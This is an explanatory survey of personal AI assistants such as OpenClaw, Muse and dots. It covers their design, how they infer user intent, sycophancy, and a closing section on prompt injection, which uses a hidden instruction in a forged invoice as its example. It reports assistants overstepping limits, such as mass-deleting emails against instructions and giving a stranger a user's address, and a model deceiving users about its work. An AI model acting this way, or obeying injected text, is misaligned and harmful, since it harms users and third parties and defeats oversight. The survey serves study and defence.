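# Trust, Explainability and Security Research for Personal AI Assistants

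## What a personal AI assistant is and what it is trusted with

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that uses tools, memory and credentials to carry out tasks for one individual. A credential is a password, token or key that lets its holder act in an account. Credentials are the main difference between an assistant and a chatbot. If a customer asks a chatbot how to dispute a phone bill, it drafts a letter for her to send. An assistant with access to her email and calendar can also send the letter, watch for the reply and add the refund date to her calendar. The best-known assistants at the end of 2026 are OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines, Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI. An assistant's user is the person it acts for, and its provider is the company or project that builds or runs it. A third party is anyone else who deals with the assistant or is affected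 by it, such as a correspondent, a shop or a bank.

Assistants also start work without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) includes the example of a dot that notices that a television the user recently bought now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To notice the lower price, the dot must already have been looking through the user's purchases unprompted.

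Like a personal AI assistant, a recommender system, which picks the next video or advertisement, builds a detailed model of a person. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* that the two differ in who sets the objective. Both need a picture of the person's situation, a signal that tells good actions from bad ones, and a way to learn more. In a recommender, the platform usually supplies the signal (engagement, retention, revenue) and governs how it uses the data. In a personal AI that the user owns, the user does both. This is a standard for judging assistants, and those on sale may not meet it, since a company that depends on advertising revenue can also run an assistant.

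A company's business agent may use the same model and tools as a personal assistant, but the company gives it its instructions and authority, and the customer it talks to is a third party. The company also usually has an IT department to support the agent. A personal assistant's user typically decides what it can access, even though she wanted the assistant so that she could stop thinking about tasks like managing her inbox.

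### How the parts fit together

A personal AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The text it receives at a given step is its context, which consists of the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any emails or web pages the assistant has just opened. The model has no other information about the current situation. It receives the context as a single run of text, with the user's words next to a stranger's, and much of the security research starts from that fact.

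Tools are functions that the model can call, such as searching mail, opening a page or making a payment. The model writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software carries it out. OpenClaw adds skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs, and outsiders can publish them. Memory consists of notes that the software keeps between conversations and adds to the context when they look relevant. For example, a remark in March about a friend's allergy can affect a dinner menu in June. Stored credentials give the tools access to the user's accounts. The model need not see these credentials. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can use a password without seeing it.

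The last part is the software that runs the loop, which engineers call the harness. It sends the context to the model, reads the reply, runs any tool call in it, appends the result to the context and sends the updated context back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops to ask the user something. Because the harness is conventional code, it can enforce a rule such as "no payment without the user's consent" more reliably than an instruction in the model's context, which the model may misread or override.

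These parts often come from different people and organizations. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that different contributors may write or operate the parts of a single agent, which can include the model, the harness, add-on skills, a system for looking things up, the user's memory and sub-agents (further agents that handle part of a task). In OpenClaw, for example, the harness comes from an open-source project, the model usually comes from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the skills sometimes come from strangers.

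There is a simple mathematical reason why assistants ask for so much access. Talebirad and colleagues write S for the user's situation at a given moment, H for everything the system has observed about her up to then, and A for the action it takes. The system computes A from H, so

$$I(S; A) \le I(S; H)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An action cannot reflect more about the user's life than the observations behind it do. A better model can make better use of the calendar it has, but it cannot deduce a hospital appointment that nobody entered. The inequality gives only a ceiling. It does not show that more data would help a particular assistant, and an action can depend closely on the user's situation without doing her any good. Still, it explains the pressure: once models are capable, the remaining way to make an assistant more personal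 is to let it see more.

### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a user tells her assistant to pay the plumber's invoice in her inbox and book his return visit. A human helper who knew the household would need no further instruction, but the assistant has a lot to work through.

| | Paying the invoice | Booking the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The inbox, the invoice and its attachment, the earlier quote, her list of payees | Her messages with the plumber, her calendar, his booking page |
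| Infer | Which message is the genuine invoice; whether she wants to pay before he has finished the job | What the visit is for and how long it will take; which empty hours in the calendar are really free |
| Disclose | The plumber's name and account, the amount and a reference, all to the bank | Her address, her phone number and times when someone will be at home, all to the plumber |
| Do | Transfer the money | Send a message or fill in a form, then add a calendar entry |

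Whoever runs the language model also receives what the assistant puts into the context, unless the model runs on the user's own machine.

Suppose the quote said that half the money is due after the return visit, but the assistant pays the whole sum at once. It has followed the user's words but missed what she meant, which is a failure of alignment. Or suppose an attacker sends a copy of the invoice with a line, in white type on a white page, that tells any AI system reading it to use a new bank account. If the assistant obeys, its security has failed. This attack is a prompt injection, in which instructions placed in what the assistant reads make it act against the user's wishes. The invoice is untrusted content, meaning text, images or tool output that someone other than the user or provider could have written.

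The privacy failure is less obvious because the assistant's reply is true and answers the question. When the plumber asks whether Tuesday would suit, the assistant says that the user will be in hospital that day and the house will be empty. Finally, the user asks why the payment was £480 when she remembers £430. The assistant tells her that the difference is tax, but it took the figure from an older estimate. The explanation is plausible but isn't why the assistant paid that amount, and she has no easy way to find out.

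In each of these cases, the assistant could send her the same cheerful message saying that the plumber has been paid and will be back on Thursday. But the cases need different fixes. If the money went to a stranger's account, an attacker might have redirected it, or the assistant might have misread two similar names. A filter that catches hidden instructions would not prevent the misreading. An approval prompt, which asks the user to permit an action before the assistant takes it, could prevent either problem, provided that it shows her the account number and she checks it.

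### From a mail agent to Muse and dots

*Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described much of this problem as two difficulties, competence and trust. The first was how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second was how to make users comfortable delegating to it. Users could trust rules they wrote themselves, but writing them required too much of the user. A system that experts had given knowledge in advance was unfamiliar to its user.

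Maes proposed an agent that learned by watching its user. Her mail agent recorded what the user did with each message, compared new messages with old ones, and predicted the next action with a confidence score. The user set two confidence thresholds, a higher one called "do-it" and a lower one called "tell-me". The agent acted on its own above the "do-it" threshold, and offered a suggestion and waited when its confidence fell between the two. Maes expected trust to build gradually as the user saw what the agent had learned. Language models have changed that order. They are competent at many tasks before they know anything about the user, and people connect a whole inbox on the first day.

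In the 2000s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a far larger attempt called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), led by SRI International. CALO was meant to manage an office worker's mail, meetings and tasks, and its researchers also studied what explanations users wanted from it. The voice assistant Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, grew out of the project.

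The current wave of personal AI assistants began in November 2025, when the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software that became OpenClaw after several name changes. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram, and can reach mail, calendars, messaging accounts and other services that the user connects. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a measure of interest rather than use. In February a computer science student, Jack Luo, found that his assistant had set up a dating profile for him and was screening matches, though he had not explicitly told it to. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install, but it stored passwords unencrypted and left its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, off by default.

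Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people who would never install a personal AI agent themselves. They use it through a chat window. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information. Users choose which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. Muse can fill in forms, negotiate, and pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that a separate program, the Sentinel, checks whatever Muse sends to the internet. Meta opened Muse to the EU on 7 December, as announced in *Meet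 Muse* (Meta, 2026).

OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September, at first for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reported that each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, and that its user sets a goal and the boundaries within which it may act alone. A dot can work with more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAIのAIエージェント「dots」提供開始* (2026), from the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists tasks ranging from scheduling and travel to budgeting and writing software.

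*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes the everyday tasks a dot handled for the journalist Casey Newton when he tried it out. It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered his bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance broker's form. For the form, it found his lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. OpenAI launched dots a day after announcing that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

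On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager. Plus users in the United States are also getting Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

A few weeks after Meta launched Muse, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, with seven-day retention of 30%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Many of the people who tried it therefore soon stopped using it, though the cause could be distrust, boredom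 or something else. Some people who would like an assistant deliberately hold back. The security expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he keeps his email, bank details and health records from both Muse and dots, because the assistants could be "taken advantage of" or go beyond what he had told them to do.

### What researchers want solved

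*Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) is a roadmap from a January 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It proposes an agent that operates a computer and has controlled access to a personal knowledge graph, a structured store of facts about the user with machine-readable policies that govern how the agent may use them. In the paper's scenario, Sam, who is pre-diabetic, is cooking Thai food for Jane, who is allergic to shellfish. Sam's agent filters recipes by his health limits and his commute, and consults Jane's agent, which reports that she hates coriander. When Sam's agent suggests cauliflower rice, he declines because it is a special occasion, and the agent drops the suggestion.

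That small refusal raises one of the roadmap's open problems: whether an agent should match its user's preferences or look after her welfare. Others are when to interrupt the user, how to trace an action back to the data behind it, and who is liable for harm. Bonatti and colleagues expect progress in three stages. Agents first gain access to personal data, then send requests directly to websites instead of looking at the screen, and finally form networks that settle matters among several users. Commercial products have moved quickly into the first stage. When the roadmap appeared, OpenAI's earlier agent Operator handed control back to the user for log-ins and card details, but a dot can now sign in by itself. Muse offers a choice between reading mail and also sending it, which is still much coarser than a policy on each fact.

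Security engineers traditionally want three properties for data: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (it is accurate and nobody has improperly altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that the field is good at availability and working on confidentiality but has never properly solved integrity, a problem that predates AI. Without integrity, the other two are worth little, since they only guard wrong data or deliver it reliably. An assistant that acts on outdated or corrupted information about its user does harm even if no secret leaks.

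Schneier's remedy is to separate the store of personal data from the AI systems that use it, so that security specialists can improve the store without waiting for changes to those systems. He sets six requirements. The store should accept many kinds of data, including what other systems have inferred about the user, and serve many different models. It should provide proof to outsiders, such as lenders, that its data are accurate. The user should be able to control access in detail, revoke it easily and see who has looked at the data. The store must withstand attempts to read its data or add false data, and people without security training must be able to use it.

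Muse instead keeps both the agent and the user's data in Meta's virtual machine. Schneier discloses an interest here, since he works on a data-storage protocol at the company Inrupt. His argument rests on security principles, not a trial of such a store, and seems strongest for facts that don't change. A store with good integrity could show that the plumber's account number is the one the user saved last year, but it could not verify the invoice that arrived this morning or ensure that the model reads either of them correctly.

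Jenkins and colleagues describe a workshop in Valencia on 11–13 March 2026 that produced the broadest list of problems. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government took part in a horizon scan, a structured attempt to foresee problems in a fast-moving field. After an introductory talk that used OpenClaw as its example, they worked in three fixed groups. On the first day they asked what people would use AI agents for and what security and privacy problems would follow. On the second they discussed what stands in the way of solving those problems, and on the third what researchers, developers and policymakers should do. Each day, participants wrote down ideas alone, clustered them in groups of four or five and then merged the clusters. The facilitators summarised the results, and the next day's work started from that summary.

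The organisers sorted the results into four themes. The first, responsibility, covers legal compliance, governance and liability. Here Jenkins and colleagues widen the idea of a breach to include manipulation, unsafe recommendations and discriminatory outcomes as well as break-ins. They also describe a paradox of traceability. Reconstructing an error requires records of what the system read and did, but those records are themselves a form of surveillance. A log detailed enough to establish why the plumber received £480 would contain her correspondence, her payments and the hours when her house is empty. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, limits on who may read incident records and selective disclosure. To test such designs, they propose checking whether users, developers, regulators and courts can each get the answers they are entitled to without seeing irrelevant personal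 information. Because the workshop collected expert judgement, its results can show which problems specialists take seriously but not how often those problems occur.

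## Acting on what the user meant

An assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits her, at her request and in a way she would expect. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose roughly this definition, which requires more than obedience, in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). An assistant that moves her savings to a better account without being asked is misaligned even if she ends up richer. So is one that gets her a refund by lying to the shop, if she would not have expected it to lie.

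Four easily confused things can guide such an assistant. The instruction is what the user literally said. The intention is what she meant to achieve by saying it. Her preferences are standing likes and habits that apply across many tasks. Her interests are whatever would make her life go better, whether or not she realizes it.

In the plumber example, each of these leads to a different action. Following her instruction to pay the invoice means sending £480. She intended to pay only what she owes now, which under the quote is half, or £240. She prefers to pay household bills from the joint account, so the £240 should come from there. But if his earlier repair is still under guarantee, it is in her interest to pay nothing and email him politely about the guarantee. An assistant can follow the instruction while knowing almost nothing about her, but to serve her interests it has to know about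 the guarantee and be right that she would rather claim on it than stay on good terms with a plumber who comes out on Sundays.

Developers mostly train AI systems on the preferences that people reveal by choosing or clicking, as Gabriel and Keeling point out. They object that these preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has learned to put up with).

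They also argue that an assistant can wrong others besides the user. Their account covers four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer (here, the provider) and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party to another's detriment, or if it does harm that helps nobody. This gives eight kinds of failure, shown here with household examples.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
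|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It steers her towards goals that are easy for it to meet |
| Assistant | Society | It posts false reviews while chasing a target of its own |
| User | Society | She has it book five restaurants for one dinner and cancel four |
| Provider | User | It recommends a plumber who pays the provider commission |
| Provider | Society | The provider skimps on testing, and shops have to field garbled calls |
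| Society | User | It refuses her a lawful purchase for the sake of a collective goal |
| Nobody | User | It deletes her photographs by mistake |
| Nobody | Society | It hangs up on callers whose accents it cannot follow |

Gabriel and Keeling's account leaves out the case of a user who gains at the assistant's expense, because they assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing. The word "disproportionately" in their account is hard to define, since some partiality towards the user is acceptable. Nobody thinks it is wrong, for example, for an assistant to book a table that somebody else then can't have. Gabriel and Keeling want a fair public process to produce principles that define when partiality becomes unfair. They observe that developers currently often settle such questions privately.

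### When to act and when to ask

An assistant rarely knows for certain what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem a mathematical form that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine share one reward, written R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), where s is the state of the world, a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are what each of them does, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ, watches what she does and revises those probabilities. Both want to maximise

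$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The machine has no goal of its own here. It earns reward only by giving her what she wants, so it has a reason to find out.

She also has a reason to teach the machine what she values. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then it makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the machine begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. The machine would conclude that she favours paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but the machine can take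 this as a sign that she has little preference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. This works only if the machine interprets her choice as a signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on these games, lists among their distinctive features that what an action reveals depends on the human's whole strategy. An assistant that treats her past purchases as a plain record of her tastes cannot account for that strategy.

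A small calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Say a correct action is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one costs her 100, doing nothing is worth 0, and answering a question costs her 2. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. Acting on the guess is worth, on average,

$$10p - 100(1 - p) = 110p - 100$$

Acting straight away beats doing nothing once p passes 100/110, about 91%. If the assistant asks and the answer settles the matter, the user gains 10 and loses 2, so asking is worth 8. Acting straight away is better than asking only when 110p − 100 is more than 8, so p must exceed 108/110, about 98%. At 95%, acting would benefit the user on average, but the assistant should still ask because asking would benefit her more.

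In general, if a correct action gains g, a wrong one loses l and a question costs c, the assistant should act without asking only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{g + l}$$

If reordering the wrong coffee would cost the user 10, the assistant only needs to be 90% sure of what she meant before acting. If a mistaken transfer to a stranger would cost her 1,000, it needs to be 99.8% sure.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. According to a lecture by Mutlu, Horvitz's analysis uses two threshold probabilities to determine whether the system should act, open a dialogue or do nothing. Maes's mail agent also had two thresholds, but its user set them by hand, whereas Horvitz based his on expected utility.

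The calculation is a simplification that gives every question the same penalty, even though the twentieth question of the day is more annoying than the first. An assistant that is 97% sure gains 6.7 on average by acting, so it should stop asking once the penalty exceeds 3.3. The calculation also assumes that the user's reply always leads to the right action. If it does so only 95% of the time, asking gains 2.5 on average instead of 8, and the assistant should act once it is about 93% sure. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests models with simulated users, some of whom answer vaguely or unreliably or lose patience.

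Some questions are more useful than others. For an assistant that can ask only a few, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) values each question by how much its answer should improve the final result. It tests this approach on requests for images, such as a picture of a family having breakfast, where the assistant could ask about almost anything.

The most serious omission concerns θ, because the game assumes that the human knows what she wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) state in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that she has full information, and they keep this assumption even though they drop the one that she acts rationally. Real users often find out what they want only when they see an option, like the cook in the Dagstuhl scenario who learned that he didn't want cauliflower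 rice when his agent suggested it. A household adds another difficulty, because its members want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people may have reason to misstate their wishes to get a better share.

### What assistants do with vague requests

The calculation assumes that the assistant notices its own uncertainty, but in recent experiments assistants often didn't. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates an iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery. It tests seven models on 130 requests with missing details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The assistant can find the restaurant in Jordan's history, but it has to ask Jordan, played by another language model, for the time and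 the size of the party.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every detail right on only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for about 44% of the details that only Jordan knew, and no other model asked for more than 26%. Ning and colleagues read through failed runs of two models and found that they failed to ask in two ways. Sometimes the model identified a missing detail but guessed instead of asking. The reasoning of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered asking and then rejected the idea. At other times the model did not recognize that there was a decision to make. For example, when a request for a round trip gave no dates, a model left the app's pre-filled dates in place.

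More memory did not cure this. When Qwen3.8-27B received the 50 past events most relevant to the task, its score on details it could infer rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history added nothing further. Its score on details that only Jordan knew barely moved, and with more history it asked for fewer of them. Telling the models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting helped more:

| Model | When it could ask | Tasks fully right | Share of needed details it asked for | Share of its questions that were needed | Messages to Jordan per task |
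|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Whenever it chose | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Also in a round of questions at the start | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Whenever it chose | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Also in a round of questions at the start | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

With the opening round, more than half of Sonnet 5's questions were unnecessary. Unlike a real user, Jordan never tires of questions. The inference scores may also overstate how well the models would do with real users, because the designers edited Jordan's history wherever it failed to show a clear preference, and few people's habits are that consistent.

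Some of a model's successes may be guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives models images from the user's point of view and a request that could fit more than one item on a website, then has them pick an item. Its reviewers checked 78 successful runs by four models and found that in 69, the model had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request. It picked the right one either by luck or from a cue the reviewers couldn't find.

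The effect of an unclear request also depends on which part is unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, including OpenClaw, over 20,160 runs. The tasks involved command lines and tools rather than household errands. An unclear goal cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, so the user would at least notice that something had gone wrong. Unclear constraints cut the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which holds a model to rules that nobody told it. But users often leave rules unstated, just as they wouldn't think to tell a human helper not to read their medical letters while looking for an invoice.

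A model can, it seems, learn to ask when a request is vague. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a model to judge when a question is worth asking. On a standard set of instructions, the trained model asked a question for 85.6% of the vague ones and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The set includes no user history, so it doesn't test whether the model would ask for something it could have looked up. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates research agents that ask from those that state an assumption and carry on, and from those that don't notice the request is vague. Reading a stated assumption takes the user less effort than answering a question. It may be enough for a calendar entry, but it doesn't help with a bank transfer, because the money has gone by the time the user reads it.

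### Learning from approval

Assistants also learn from how people react. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. The raters are usually strangers to the user, and Gabriel and Keeling warn that their preferences can end up determining how a model treats people quite unlike them. Memory is more personal. When the user corrects the assistant or rejects a suggestion, the software can save a note of it without changing the model.

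Both methods depend on approval, which is an imperfect guide to benefit. Talebirad and colleagues use R for the user's immediate verdict on an action and U for her later, considered judgement of whether it did her good. The assistant observes R immediately but may never observe U. If it learns to maximise R, R can rise while U stays the same or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it.

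One result to expect is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Suppose the user decides that the plumber has overcharged her and asks the assistant to write him an angry letter. If it writes the letter, she is pleased that evening. If it points out that the invoice matches the quote, she may rate the answer poorly, though a month later she would be glad of it. A system that learns only from her immediate reactions will learn to agree with her. Memory can make this worse, since a note that she dislikes being contradicted looks like any other preference.

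Users often meet agents that agree with them too readily, but they rarely complain about it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6,623 reports of failures from Reddit, mostly from forums about coding tools. Only 1.4% of them concerned agents that gave way to the user against the evidence, yet 15 of 17 experienced users said they had met that failure when it was described to them. Of 16 who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the study's 73 participants had named it when asked to recall a failure of their own. The groups are small and the study doesn't identify what causes the behaviour, but people do not seem to count agreement as a fault until someone describes it to them, so a provider that waits for complaints will hear little. Asking users again after some weeks whether an action had helped would give a slower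 but better signal.

### Rules written in advance

A user can also set her rules before any task begins, when there is not yet an answer that might please her. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the user picks ready-made sets of rules, for instance for a vegan household or a Jewish dietary code, and sets how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the assistant can act on a plan, a separate program checks the plan against her rules and against a minimum ethical standard that she cannot switch off. The program then approves the plan, blocks it, changes it or asks her. In tests the prototype reduced harmful output by up to 98.3%, but those tests used harmful requests, so they mostly measured the minimum standard and give little evidence of whether the assistant would keep gelatine out of a vegan's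 shopping.

People may not use such rules in the way designers hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, a second decided only on actions a model flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action.

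The rules themselves accounted for few of the extra actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then mostly said yes when the assistant asked. They approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this way. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers to their group without randomisation, which weakens the comparison a little. Some of the seven actions may also not have been failures. Of the 34 people who made every decision themselves, 30 let the assistant ring the airport to confirm the flight, a call they hadn't asked for but seem to have wanted.

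### Doing more than the user asked

A user's rule helps only if something enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to the computer it was on because she could not stop it from her phone. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that her main inbox was too large for the "check with me" prompts she had relied on, and mentions compaction, in which a harness shortens a context that has grown too long. Compaction can remove a rule that exists only in the context.

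*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes a case that involved no attacker. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a collection, all without telling him. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Every step helped to sell the keyboard, which was the only goal it had. Robb had presumably never thought to say that strangers should not come to the house unannounced.

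Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, measured this kind of failure in a simulated town of shops, clinics and correspondents. In one type of trap, the user's wording might suggest sending a message but doesn't permit it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hasn't approved. Each trap has a matching task in which the user does want the message sent, so an assistant cannot do well by refusing everything. Three models with only basic instructions avoided contacting people without permission in 45%, 65% and 68% of runs. In 74% of runs across all the traps, which also covered private details in shared conversations, OpenClaw did nothing the user hadn't agreed to.

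Fo, an assistant from the company Wajo, kept to what the user had agreed in 94% of runs. Most of its improvement over the three models with basic instructions, which had the same tools, came from its harness. Even without Fo's final check, which holds back doubtful messages until the user has seen them, the figure was 88%. However, on tasks where the user wanted the assistant to go ahead, she had to answer Fo 0.42 times per run, against 0.06 to 0.19 for the basic models. The check also removed details she had asked to share, such as her travel dates. Wajo was testing its own product, and OpenClaw had fewer tools, so the ranking deserves some caution. The weakness of models with basic instructions is easier to believe, since the test included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

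Coding agents can finish a task and still do damage by taking sensible-looking steps that the user never sanctioned. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a risk of authorisation rather than capability. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what Claude Code was authorised to do, its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Claude Code had been following that sentence rather than working out the same limits from the task, and users of personal assistants seldom write such a sentence.

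An agent can also harm third parties. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent built on OpenClaw that offered a contribution to a software project. The project's maintainer rejected the contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used a general-purpose agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for when a user understands what the system did and accepts that it did it well, but still wishes it had not acted without her permission. Fifteen of the students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do. Their reaction fits the part of Gabriel and Keeling's definition that requires the user to have asked.

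### Whether to override a stated wish

Sometimes the assistant understands what the user wants but has reason to think it is a bad idea. One reason to override her is that she may be misinformed. For example, she may tell the assistant to pay an invoice that her husband paid yesterday. People also want things that damage their health or their savings, so an assistant that always complies will sometimes harm them. The assistance game can also support overriding her. It treats her words as evidence about θ, so if she can misjudge how to get what she wants, a confident enough machine should sometimes act against what she says.

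The first objection concerns autonomy. Gabriel and Keeling ask how people who depend on well-meaning assistants could be sure that they still controlled their own lives. The second objection is practical. The assistant sees only part of a user's life, and if it is wrong about her interests and also free to ignore her corrections, she can't fix the mistake. A provider could also present its own interests as the user's.

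The two sides disagree less when other people could be hurt. Gabriel and Keeling draw on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm others, and few would object if an assistant refused to help its user stalk someone. When the risk is only to the user, the assistant can tell her that the invoice looks paid and wait for an answer, which takes only one question. Quietly leaving the bill unpaid, or paying a different sum because it thinks that is better for her, is hard to defend on present evidence. The best model in iPrefBench failed to ask for more than half of the details that only the user knew, so it is in no position to overrule her about what is good for her.

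It is harder to tell what a user meant when her current request conflicts with her earlier wishes. iPrefBench counts the latest instruction as correct when it conflicts with habit, so if Jordan usually takes the cheapest ride and today asks for a premium one, he should get it. That seems right for habits. But suppose another user has set a rule against online gambling to its strictest level so that it will hold at two in the morning, and at that hour she tells the assistant to place a bet. Placing the bet and refusing to place it would each override something she said. The assistant has more reason to follow the rule if she knew when she made it that she would later want to break it, and if she can still repeal it the next day.

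## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

To do what its user meant, an assistant must be able to tell which words are the user's. In a prompt injection, it follows instructions that someone else has planted in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation, an image or the output of a tool. Researchers often call the attack "indirect" because the attacker types nothing into the assistant and waits for it to fetch the text. The user may not have to type anything either, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. An assistant that checks the inbox automatically can read the attacker's email while the user is asleep.

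Besides redirecting one payment, the hidden line in the forged copy of the plumber's invoice could make the assistant attach the user's bank statement to its reply, or save a note that the plumber has changed banks, which would misdirect the next payment too. A forged invoice that gives a false account number but contains no instructions for the assistant is ordinary invoice fraud. A careful person could still pay it, and so could an assistant that ignored every embedded instruction.

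### Jailbreaks, phishing and the confused deputy

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its provider's rules, perhaps by explaining how to steal a car, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. Google drew the same distinction in April 2026, when it published a search of the web for prompt injections. The distinction matters for defence because a model can learn to refuse to explain car theft to anyone, but a prompt injection can make an assistant do something normal, such as share a folder or pay a bill, that is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

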